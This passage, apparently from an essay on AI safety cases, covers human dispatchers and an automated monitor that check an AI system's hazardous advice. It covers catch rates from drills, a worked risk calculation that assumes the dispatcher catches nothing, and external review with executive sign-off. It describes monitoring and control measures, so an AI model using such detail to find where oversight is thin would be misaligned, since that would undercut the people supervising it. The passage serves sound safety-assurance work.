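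This is a fair criticism of any procedure that gives people responsibility without the time or information to use it. A good safety case makes such an arrangement harder to hide, because the company has to state how often it expects dispatchers to catch a mistake and support that figure with results from drills. If the company assumes dispatchers will catch 90% of mistakes and they catch only 60%, the people who approved the system are at fault. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) similarly accepts more autonomy in critical infrastructure only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take over in time.

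Reviewers can also recalculate the risk as if the dispatcher caught nothing. In the example, the monitor misses 10% of hazardous advice, so without the dispatcher, hazardous advice would get through once in 10,000 hours, which just fails to meet the target. The company is therefore relying on the dispatcher and has to provide enough staff, training and time for the job.

A safety case can still become paperwork that doesn't improve safety if the company writes it, reviews it and keeps the drill results to itself. Reviewers from outside the company should see all the results, including the failures, and a named executive should sign for the assumption about how many mistakes dispatchers will catch.
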